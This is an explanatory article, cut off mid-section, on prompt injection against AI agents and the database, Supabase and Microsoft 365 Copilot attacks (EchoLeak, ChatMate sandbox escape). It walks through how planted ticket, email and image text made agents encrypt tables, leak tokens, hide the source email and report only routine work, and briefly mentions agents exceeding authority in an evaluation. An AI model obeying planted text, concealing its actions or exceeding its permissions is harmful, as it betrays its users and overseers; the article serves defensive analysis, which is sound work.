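# Prompt injection that gets past an AI system's defences and acts on backend systems

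## How text that a model reads becomes an operation on a backend

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text in reply. The attacker puts instructions into the model's input, and the model follows them instead of those from the software's developer or user. If the software only displays the model's reply, the harm is a bad reply. But many systems now let a model search a database, send mail, run code or move money, so a paragraph in a support ticket can cause a payment. The backend is the set of databases, payment services, mail servers, code runners and build systems that carry out these operations. An unintended operation is a backend operation that the user did not ask for, or one that the user asked for but with details the attacker chose.

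The name "prompt injection" first appeared in a Twitter post in May 2022 and caught on that September. Riley Goodside had just published examples in which he asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a sentence that contained an order, and the model obeyed the order. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) pointed out that people were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a stranger typed. He arrived at the same name independently, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The targets at that stage were mostly toys, such as a recruitment company's Twitter bot that strangers provoked into posting threats. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection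 reliably.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that read or change other systems. The steps in the loop are much the same across products.

1. The developer's software begins the prompt (the text that the model will read) with a system prompt: standing instructions about the job and its limits, plus a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
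2. The software adds the user's request.
3. It adds any content that the job needs and that is already at hand, such as a document the user has open. More content arrives later, through tools.
4. The model reads everything so far and produces either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
5. Ordinary software carries out the call. It logs in to the backend with a credential, usually a key or token that the developer stored beforehand.
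6. The software adds the result to the prompt and the model reads the whole thing again. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the model produces an answer rather than another call.

In step 5, the model requests an operation and other code runs it. This is easy to misread because people often speak of the model "sending" an email or "deleting" a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract between application and model, in which the result then returns to the conversation. For tools that developers define themselves, Anthropic specifies that the code runs in the developer's own application. A program could therefore always refuse a request before the operation runs. In the simplest designs, the program checks that the request is well formed and then runs it.

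Step 6 matters because text accumulates in the prompt. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, in which OpenAI describes its coding agent, the prompt grows with the conversation, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A hostile sentence in the second tool result will usually still be in the prompt when the model writes the fortieth call.

### A refund agent, with and without an attacker

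Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with three tools that read customer tickets, look up orders and issue refunds. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination account, since customers sometimes change banks. The system prompt permits refunds of up to £100 for damaged goods. A shop employee asks the agent to deal with the next ticket.

In a run with no injection, the ticket is from a customer whose £40 kettle arrived cracked. The model reads the complaint through the ticket tool, then looks up the customer's order number with the order tool, which confirms the price and shows that the kettle was delivered on Tuesday. The model requests a £40 refund to the card used to buy it. The shop's software passes the request to the payment service using the shop's own key, and the service pays the refund and returns a confirmation. The model then writes the employee a two-line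 summary.

Now an attacker opens an account, buys something cheap and files a ticket. The ticket contains an ordinary complaint and, further down, a passage written to look like an instruction from the shop's staff. The passage names a different order, a sum of £900 and an account that the attacker controls. The employee makes the same request as before. The model reads the ticket, mistakes the passage for a real instruction, and outputs a refund call containing the attacker's three values. The shop's software forwards the call because it is well formed, and the payment service pays the refund because the key is valid.

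No component malfunctioned in the usual sense. The ticket system stored the text as written, and the payment service carried out an authenticated request. No software enforced the £100 limit, which existed only as a sentence in the prompt. In the payment service's log, the two runs look alike apart from the numbers. The employee had asked for the ticket to be handled, and a refund was a plausible part of that, but the attacker supplied the arguments. If the employee had asked only for a summary, they would not have intended any refund at all.

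A customer who gets a £40 refund by lying about a cracked kettle has committed fraud, not prompt injection, and a human clerk might well believe the same lie. Prompt injection occurs when the agent carries out text in the ticket as an instruction instead of assessing it as a claim.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Willison's first examples were of direct injection, in which the attacker types to the system. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the system will read later. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form to the literature. Greshake and colleagues noted that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. Once applications began to fetch web pages and emails for the model, an attacker with no access to the application could reach other people's sessions.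 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, since the planted text could control whether and how the application called other services.

They also classified the ways an attacker can get the text to the model. The attacker can put it on a public page for a search to retrieve, or email it to the victim. They can also trick users into pasting it themselves, hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. Pasted text arrives in the user's own turn, so a system that trusts whatever the user types will trust it too.

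The refund agent is a target for indirect injection because its user is the employee, and the ticket is only material the agent reads. If the shop put the same agent in a chat window on its website, a customer who typed the same attack into it would be attempting direct injection. The software can treat that customer as a stranger and limit the session accordingly, but a poisoned ticket takes effect in a session the shop opened for its own staff.

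Jailbreaking has a different aim from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Willison (2024) objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks a model's built-in safety filters to get forbidden content out of it. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, and an attack only counts as prompt injection if the application does this. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) observed that developers who confuse the two, and think the subject is chatbots giving out napalm recipes, will treat it as an embarrassment for the model vendor and ignore it.

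The boundary is less clear in practice. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a source with more authority, such as the developer. Agents can also exceed their authority with no attacker involved. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident in August.

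### Why the database cure does not transfer

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A poorly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's text, such as a username, into the middle of a command. If the text includes characters that mark the end of a value, the database treats whatever follows them as a further command and runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and the username separately. The database works out the command's structure before filling in the value, so the value can't alter that structure. If the username contains SQL, the database only looks for a customer with that username and finds none.

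*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups SQL injection with buffer overflows, where data spills into a program's control state, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text becomes part of a web page's code. It argues that defenders succeeded in each case by changing the structure rather than by getting better at spotting hostile input. In 2022, Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, a way to call GPT-3 with the instruction in one parameter and the data in another. One GPT-3 variant already accepted the two separately, but text in the data field could still take over the model. By April 2023, he had added a note that such parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

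A database parser can use SQL's grammar to tell which characters are command and which are value, but English has no grammar that makes this distinction. "Please refund order 512" may be a request, a quotation from a customer, or the subject line of a complaint about a refund that never came. The software can send the system prompt and the ticket in separately labelled fields, but the model receives the fields and their labels as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes.

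The UK's National Cyber Security Centre goes further and argues that the SQL comparison does harm. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote that security engineers who know SQL injection hear the word "injection" and expect a similar fix. He argued that there may never be a complete cure, because a language model only ever predicts the next token. He told developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warned that generative AI could repeat the history of SQL injection, which first came to light in the 1990s. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves.

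The argument from architecture is incomplete, however, because a model with no built-in boundary may still be able to learn a good one. Developers do train models to treat text differently depending on its label, but how well the learned boundary holds has to be measured.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, supplied a definition. Take a task s, some data d, and a probe x, which is a small extra instruction. Write g(a, b) for the model's distribution of outputs when a is in the instruction slot and b is in the data slot. The separation score is the average, over many such triples, of

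D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term has the probe sitting in the data and the second has it among the instructions. A model that simply glued its two inputs together would produce the same output either way and score zero.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so Zverev and colleagues estimated it with 9,160 test items. Each probe has a witness, a word that will appear in the output only if the model acts on the probe. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called, so the witness is "murder". A model that treats the probe as data will report that the passage is negative and never mention crows. The empirical score is calculated only from items where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those items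 where the witness is absent when the probe is in the data instead.

None of the models they tested achieved high separation. Rewording the prompt and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were answering single prompts, so the results don't establish how today's agents behave. One of their examples is still useful because it involves no attacker. They told Microsoft's Phi-3-medium to act as an email client, summarise some emails, and never act on requests inside them. One email, a friendly note about a team-building event, asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model emitted a call to send one.

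Ye and colleagues studied the internal activations of more recent models. Software tags each part of a prompt with its role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then gave four models text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output. The classifier still assigned it to the user with an average probability between 76% and 88%, which shows that the models' internal representation of who was speaking depended mainly on the style of the text.

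Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the model identified the planted command least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. Ye and colleagues conclude that models that resist injection do so by recognising attacks they saw in training. The figures support this for the models they probed, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters, but it is not known whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally.

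### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file. One user named that file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

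Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its owner, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He added that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the extra permission. The refund agent can become unsafe in the same way. While it only summarises tickets, a planted instruction can produce a misleading summary. If the developer then adds a refund tool and changes nothing else, anyone who can file a ticket has a route to the shop's payment key. The attacker has no right to issue refunds, but the agent does, and it acts on the text of the attacker's ticket.

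Hardy's proposed capabilities solve the compiler's problem. A capability is a token that identifies a file and also grants the right to write to it. A user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who has no token for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it. David C argues that a language model, unlike the compiler, is "inherently confusable" because no mechanism inside it keeps the two sources of authority apart. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

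Applied strictly, the rule would stop the refund attack but also prevent the refund agent from doing its job, which is to grant refunds based on customers' tickets. Customers may request refunds but not grant them, so an agent that had read a customer's ticket could not grant one either. A shop that wants to automate refunds needs a looser rule, under which a ticket may influence whether a refund is paid but not the amount or the receiving account. Most of the difficulty of defending agents is in deciding what the text they read may influence and finding software that can enforce those limits. The model itself may still be confusable, which is why Narisetty and colleagues call injection in agents an authorisation problem and look for a solution outside the model.

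Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025 is a cruder test that a user can apply without reading code. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He cited a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone may file, and it could create pull requests that carried the private material out. His remedy is to avoid combining the three.

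The trifecta tests for theft of information, but the shop in the example loses money rather than information. The later "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison has also discussed, fits this case better because it counts access to sensitive systems as well as access to private data. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three of the listed properties in one session should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

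### Four kinds of defence and two measurements

Prompt-level defences mark, repeat or rearrange parts of the prompt to help the model distinguish instructions from data, for example by wrapping every ticket in tags. They are easy to add and can make attacks harder, but the model receives the marks as text, like the rest of the prompt.

Filters are classifiers or second models that screen the main model's input or output. A second model that reads the attacker's text can itself be injected, and Willison's first post included an example in which the planted text was also directed at the detector.

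Trained resistance is the developer's attempt to teach the model to ignore instructions it finds in data. This protects every application built on the model, but it only makes the model less likely to follow such instructions, so the model may still follow one in the next ticket.

System-level defences are rules that software outside the model enforces on tool calls, such as a rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. Some of these rules also need provenance, a record of where each value came from, so that the software can distinguish an account number in a ticket from one in the order database.

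Defences are assessed by attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the system carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero. Researchers can measure both on public test beds such as AgentDojo, in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while exposed to injections meant to divert them.

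An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts. If the model requests the £900 refund and a rule blocks it, the attack has succeeded against the model but failed against the system, so the shop loses no money. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each poisoned ticket has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who files a hundred has about a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. An adaptive attacker, who revises each ticket after seeing how the defended system handled the last, should do better. Vendors often advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison has called a failing grade in web security.

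## Agents that run database queries

The refund tool in the shop example takes three values, so an attacker who misleads the model controls only those values. Many database agents have a tool that accepts any SQL command the model writes. An attacker who misleads such a model can control the whole operation, within whatever limits the database sets for the agent's account.

### The encrypted customer table

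TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* (2026) demonstrates how much damage this kind of attack can do. Researchers at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, built an agent whose only job was to read each new support ticket and set its priority. The agent ran on a schedule with nobody watching. It reached a PostgreSQL database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent's account could read and write throughout the database, including the customer table.

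In one attack, an attacker with no database account used the description field of a public support form to plant instructions for the AI agent handling the ticket. The text urgently told the agent to carry out database work before anything else. The agent switched on PostgreSQL's own encryption extension and replaced every email address in the customer table with ciphertext, unreadable without the passphrase. It then set the ticket's priority, as it was supposed to, and reported only that. At a company attacked this way, email logins, password resets and outgoing mail would stop working. A malware scanner would find nothing, and the commands would appear in the audit log under the agent's own account. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park uses the term "return-to-tool" for this pattern, in which a planted instruction turns the agent's approved tools against the people it works for.

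The researchers needed seven versions of the text to get one that worked reliably, and used ChatGPT to help write it. They then reproduced the attack with six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and in two other agent frameworks. TrendAI gives no success rate for any of the six models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work against a current model.

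A narrower permission would have stopped the attack whichever model the agent used. The triage job only required the agent to change the priority column of one table, and PostgreSQL lets an administrator grant write access to a single column. An account with only that write permission can't change the customer table or install an extension, whatever instructions the ticket contains.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, the companion article on defences, nevertheless lists ordinary role permissions among the controls that fail, because the agent had permission to write to the email column. But the agent had that permission only because the researchers granted it, and it didn't need it to set a ticket's priority. The same article later recommends a write account limited to the priority column, which is also a role permission. TrendAI's objection applies better to an agent whose job includes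 correcting customers' email addresses. Such an agent needs permission to write to the email column, and that permission lets it write any value to any number of rows.

TrendAI also suggests that the victim might recover the passphrase from PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which it describes as a verbatim record of commands. This looks like a mistake, because the log records changes to the stored data, not the text of the commands that caused them. If the victim had kept both a backup and the log, it could instead restore the backup and replay the log up to the moment before the update. The original ticket might also contain the passphrase, unless the attacker had edited it by then.

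### Pedro and colleagues, and text that waits in a row

Research on this route goes back to August 2023, when Pedro, Carreira and colleagues published *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They studied chatbots built with LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software. Their main test application was a job board. A visitor asked a question in English, the model wrote an SQL query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer. LangChain offered a simple version that ran one query per question and an agent version that could run several. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot's account full rights over every table, which left the model as the only safeguard.

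The researchers ran seven attacks 30 times each on GPT-3.5. They later added a chatbot to a bookshop application with about two million reviews, repeated the attacks there, and tested four defences. The last column of the table below lists the defences that worked.

| Attack | Success, one query per question | Success, agent | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
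| Change a record | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
| Read out a whole table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, or preloaded data |
| Delete a table when the prompt forbids writes | 100% | 100% | Read-only role |
| Read another user's data when the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, or preloaded data |
| Plant text that falsifies another user's answer | 100% | 60% | Second model as a guard |
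| Plant text that changes a user's email address | Not possible | 100% | Read-only role, or the guard |

The first three attacks were little more than ordinary requests. LangChain's default prompt did not restrict what the model could write, so the chatbot did what the visitor asked. The visitor did not need to know SQL, because the model wrote it from a plain-language request. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) makes the same point in its account of this route.

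The last two attacks are stored injections. The attacker enters text through an ordinary form, and it stays in the database until someone else's query returns it. On the job board, the attacker put the text in a job description. When another user later asked the chatbot to list the job descriptions, the model wrote a correct and harmless query, then read the planted text in the results.

In the attack on the email address, the agent replaced a victim's address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account. It then reran the original query and answered the user's question without mentioning the malicious posting, so the reply looked normal. A filter on the chat window would also have detected nothing suspicious, since the user had typed only a reasonable question about jobs.

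Pedro and colleagues tried the attacks on six more models. Two, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the agent version. The attacks on prompt restrictions worked on every model that could run the chatbot. The attack that changed an email address was harder to reproduce. It failed on GPT-4, the most resistant model in the group. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2 the address did change, but the model either revealed the attack in its answer or got stuck repeating the update. Pedro and colleagues attributed these partial failures to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, and found no sign that the models had detected an attack.

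These models are old, so the success rates are not reliable estimates for 2026. Most of the defences in the last column are less dated. For example, a read-only role blocks a deletion whichever model issues the query. The exception is the guard, a second model that inspected query results before the chatbot read them. It added about 0.4 seconds per query, and Pedro and colleagues considered it only a partial defence because an attacker can also write text that targets the guard.

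### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, a team called General Analysis demonstrated stored injection through Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service that many developers used. Supabase's MCP server lets coding assistants query its databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest support tickets, one of which was filed by an attacker. The agent follows instructions in that ticket to read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker then opens the ticket as any customer would and reads the tokens.

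The database used row-level security, which limits which rows of a table each role can read or change, so that one customer cannot see another's rows. But the agent connected as service_role, a role exempt from those limits.

*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objected that Supabase's MCP server does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server may run at a higher privilege, as it had in this case. Both statements are accurate, but the database's rules, though correctly applied, did not protect the data because they allowed this role to read everything.

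Supabase also stated in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. This is the company's own account, though nothing in the General Analysis work contradicts it. General Analysis, TrendAI, and Pedro and colleagues all attacked systems they had set up themselves, so their results are demonstrations, not reports of real attacks. TrendAI's wording can mislead on this point, because Part III refers to "three production environments", while Part II describes the same three as a simulation, an experiment and a proof of concept.

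Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. Developers who are building and testing an application can follow this by using a copy of the data with the personal details removed. A support agent has to work with live tickets, so its security depends on which database controls still work after the model has read hostile text.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest control is to tell the model what it may do. Pedro and colleagues told their model to run only read queries and to refuse anything that would modify data. A direct request to ignore these instructions and delete a table failed, but a longer text that imitated the record of an earlier, successful deletion worked in all 30 trials.

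Their instruction to protect other users' data also failed. The application's prompt included the logged-in user's ID and an instruction to return only that user's rows. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model added a condition that made the query return nothing, as the developer intended. When the same person claimed to be user 2, the model left the condition out. Although the application had the correct user ID, it gave it to the model only as text in the prompt, which later text could contradict.

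Supabase also found that defences in its own product lowered the risk without removing it. It wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers. Warnings in a prompt cannot rule out unintended operations, and TrendAI recommends them only to make a working attack harder to find.

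### Read-only roles

An agent with a read-only role can't perform operations such as deleting a table, encrypting a column or changing an email address. It also can't copy tokens into a support ticket, so, as Willison noted, Supabase's read-only setting would have removed the attacker's way of getting the data out.

A read-only role does not prevent disclosure. If the attacker is the person using the chatbot, its answer is itself the leak. If the attacker has planted text for someone else's agent to read, they still need a way to get the data out. A read-only role stops the database from providing one, but an agent that can also send mail or fetch web pages could use those instead. This is presumably why Supabase still calls prompt injection its number one concern in read-only mode. TrendAI suggests planting fake records, such as an invented customer or API key, that raise an alert when an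 agent reads them, which catches some disclosures after the fact.

Database permissions also don't stop attacks that make the model misreport a query's results. The query is the one the user wanted, and it returns rows the user is allowed to see. Permissions control what an account can read or write, but not what the model tells the user about the results.

A tool described as read-only can also allow changes to a database. Another of TrendAI's demonstrations used a PostgreSQL MCP server built from Anthropic's reference code, which people had downloaded more than 100,000 times from the software library Docker Hub. The server logged in with an account that could write. Before each query, it opened a read-only transaction, a temporary mode in which the database blocks changes, then passed the model's text as a single string. PostgreSQL accepts several commands in one string, so the text could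 close the read-only transaction and start an ordinary one. In TrendAI's simulated support desk, a planted ticket made the agent read a table of authentication tokens and post them in the ticket's comments.

The flaw was real and publicly known. According to Datadog Security Labs, Anthropic's server was deprecated on 10 July 2025, but a package containing the flaw was still being downloaded 21,000 times a week from the NPM software registry. Docker removed its version after TrendAI reported the flaw in January 2026. TrendAI's Part III says the flaw had been public for more than a year by then, but Part II dates Datadog's disclosure to August 2025, only about half a year earlier. Download counts don't show how many copies were connected to important databases, or whether anyone attacked them.

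Supabase's server instead enforces read-only mode by running each query as a PostgreSQL user that has no permission to write, so the database refuses a write however the model phrases it. As of July 2026, developers still had to turn this mode on by including a setting in the server's address. Supabase recommends the setting, and its dashboard fills it in, but the basic sample configuration in the server's documentation omits it. The sample also omits the setting that confines the agent to one project. Without that setting, the agent can reach every project in the organisation.

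The better fix for TrendAI's support desk, and the one TrendAI prefers, is to deny the agent access to the token table, which no support ticket requires. A read-only role, even if properly enforced, would be the wrong remedy because the agent's job included replying to customers, and it could post a token by any route it used to post a reply.

### Row-level permissions

Denying an agent access to a table doesn't work when the agent needs some of its rows. TrendAI's third demonstration concerned the identity checks that banks run on new customers. A customer uploads a picture of a passport, software converts the picture to text, and an agent copies the name, number and other fields into a database. The attacker hid instructions in the picture. The agent looked up other customers' passports and wrote their details into a free-text field of the attacker's record. The website then showed the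 attacker that record to confirm.

Every operation was on the one table that the agent had to use. A row-level rule tied to the current customer would have prevented the theft, because the same query would have returned only the attacker's own row. TrendAI recommends such a rule and describes how to implement it in PostgreSQL. However, its demonstration ran on SQLite, which has no user accounts or row-level security, so a company using SQLite would have to change databases or enforce the rule in other software.

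The researchers also used this case to test how widely such attacks work. They generated 200 different texts and tried each on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. This finding is weaker than Park's description in Part I of an attack "reproduced across 13 frontier models".

Row-level rules still let an attacker do anything the current user could do with that user's rows. They also don't restrict roles that are exempt from them, as the Supabase demonstration showed. In PostgreSQL, a table's owner is normally exempt too, so an agent that logs in with the account that created the tables may have no row-level protection, even when the developer has written the rules.

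### Query rewriting

Pedro and colleagues proposed a way to get a similar effect outside the database. Their software parses each query the model writes and looks for tables the developer has marked as sensitive. It replaces each one with a subquery that selects only the current user's rows. If an attacker gets the model to request every email address, the rewritten query returns only the attacker's own. The rewriting took under two milliseconds on average.

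This defence stopped both of the attacks that read other people's data but none of the other five. It also depends on the developer listing every sensitive table and on the parser interpreting each query as the database does. The failed read-only server shows the risk, because it also constrained SQL from outside the database and did not account for something that PostgreSQL would accept. If the database has its own row-level security, it is safer to enforce the rule there.

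With preloading, the application fetches the user's own records before the conversation starts and puts them in the prompt. The model then doesn't need to query the sensitive tables, so the developer can remove its access to them. This works for a customer's address and last few orders, but not for a bookshop's two million reviews, because the model has to process everything in the prompt and the developer has to pay for it.

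### Separate credentials for each user

The agent can also connect to the database as the user it is serving. The user who falsely claimed to be user 2 would then have gained nothing, because the database would have identified them by their login, not by what they told the agent. Separate logins fix a weakness in some row-level security designs, in which all users share one database account and the application records the current user in a session setting. If any query can change that setting, an agent that writes its own SQL can change it too.

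This control works best when the attacker is the user. In stored injection, the agent acts with the victim's credentials, so the damage depends on what the victim is allowed to do. A customer's agent could expose or change that customer's own records. The developer in the Supabase scenario was authorised to read the token table, so an agent using the developer's personal login could have read it too. This is the same confused deputy problem, except that the agent misuses a person's full authority instead of a compiler's.

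The agent in the encryption case ran on a timer with no user, so its credentials had to come from the job. Here TrendAI recommends splitting the work between two agents with different accounts, one that can read the ticket but not write anything, and one that can update only the priority column. The first passes the second a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3, and software rejects anything else. Hostile text in a ticket can still mislead the first agent into sending the wrong ticket number or priority. An attacker could use this to move their own ticket to the top of the queue, or somebody else's to the bottom.

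Some jobs are too broad to reduce to two numbers. If an agent has to edit customer records, TrendAI would hold bulk changes until a person approves them. The approval screen should show the SQL, the table and the number of rows affected, because a misled agent may also write a misleading summary. In the encryption case, the agent mentioned only the ticket's new priority in its summary. Supabase also recommends manual approval of every tool call, but warns that people tire of clicking and that part of a command may be off the screen. To limit fatigue, TrendAI would ask for approval rarely. A reviewer who sees two requests a week has a reasonable chance of noticing one that would rewrite every email address in the company.

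## Microsoft 365 Copilot: two attacks through several defences

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had at least six controls between a hostile message and the data, whereas most of the database agents described so far had one. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history and adds what it finds to the prompt for a language model, which writes the answer. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may read that email.

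Security researchers have published detailed accounts of two attacks that got past every defence they encountered. EchoLeak, from 2025, copied confidential data out of Copilot. ChatMate, from 2026, ran code on the underlying server and let the attacker converse with the victim's Copilot.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, then the research department of the company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack was a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how it got past each safeguard, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, retraced the route in an academic case study. The attack met the safeguards in this order:

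1. Copilot takes questions only from employees, which keeps strangers out of the chat window. The assumption was that someone who cannot question Copilot cannot instruct it either. That stopped being true once Copilot retrieved mail from outside.
2. A classifier screened retrieved text for indirect injections and should have kept the email away from the model. It relied on injections being recognisable from their wording. The researchers phrased theirs as a request to the human recipient, and since ordinary work email is full of requests to the recipient, the classifier let it through.
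3. Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers. Without this filter, a misled model could show the user a link with stolen data written into the address. The filter's designers assumed that links would appear in the form it searched for, but the chat window also displayed links written in other forms. At this point, the researchers had an attack that needed one click.
4. The same filter was supposed to remove outside images, and it had the same gap. Images are more dangerous than links because the browser fetches them automatically, and the request delivers the address, including any data in it, to a server.
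5. A browser rule called a content security policy listed the domains from which the Copilot page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to contact it. The rule assumed that a request to a trusted domain would end there. However, a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address it received, and it passed the data on.
6. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, so a user might have noticed an odd email among them. This depended on the model reporting its sources whatever those sources contained. The email asked not to be mentioned, and the model left it out.

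Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own. No tool call carried the data out either. The model only wrote text, and the browser and Teams sent the data. A developer who reviewed only the assistant's tools would have missed this route.

"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. They did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing one long email that was relevant to many everyday workplace questions. Ravia reports that this worked across various topics but gives no success rate.

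Everything in Copilot's prompt was at risk, including the whole chat history, any emails or files it had fetched for the conversation, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attack broke confidentiality. Ravia calls the result a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but that is the wrong term because the attack altered nothing.

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began fixing the flaw on its own servers in April 2025 and finished in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and records no exploitation.

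It is less clear what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kinds of link from incoming external content, and that the patches reportedly let organisations keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Cleaning incoming mail would not by itself stop a misled model from writing a new link in its answer, so the fix presumably covered the output too.

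Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but the people using it were researchers, and the advisory records no victims. Willison (2025), in a short post that shares Ravia's title, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in how many safeguards it passed without the user doing anything unusual.

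### ChatMate

Copilot also runs code. Language models are unreliable at calculation, so when a user asks for a chart or uploads a spreadsheet, the model may write a short program and run it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain the program's effects. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Rubrik Zero Labs, 2026), Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, describes how code got out of that sandbox.

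The first obstacle was a safety check that stopped Copilot from running code that inspected its surroundings. When Lahav disguised the code as part of a routine technical task, Copilot usually ran it, but occasionally examined the concealed part first and refused.

Inside the sandbox, the code ran under an account with few rights, had no internet access and could not reach other users' sessions. Lahav found a mistake in the permissions on one file that let this account take over the root account, which has full control of the sandbox. Root access alone was of little use, because the sandbox was disposable and still offline, but it let him watch the sandbox's network traffic. From that traffic he learned that Microsoft had built the sandbox on Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a product that any customer can rent. He could then study an identical environment from his own account without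 going through the chatbot.

Lahav escaped the sandbox through Azure's container runtime. A container is an isolated package in which a program runs, and the runtime is the software that starts containers on a server, known as a node. One of the runtime's services, which ran on the node, accepted requests from code in the sandbox without checking who sent them. It also didn't check names properly, so a malicious name could make it write a file almost anywhere on the node. Because the service ran as root, Lahav used this to take full control of the node.

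Unlike the sandbox, the node had internet access, because it has to download software and communicate with the rest of Azure. Lahav could now copy out any document that the user's Copilot sent to the sandbox. For about a week he thought the attack could do no more than that, since most of a user's mail and files never go to the sandbox.

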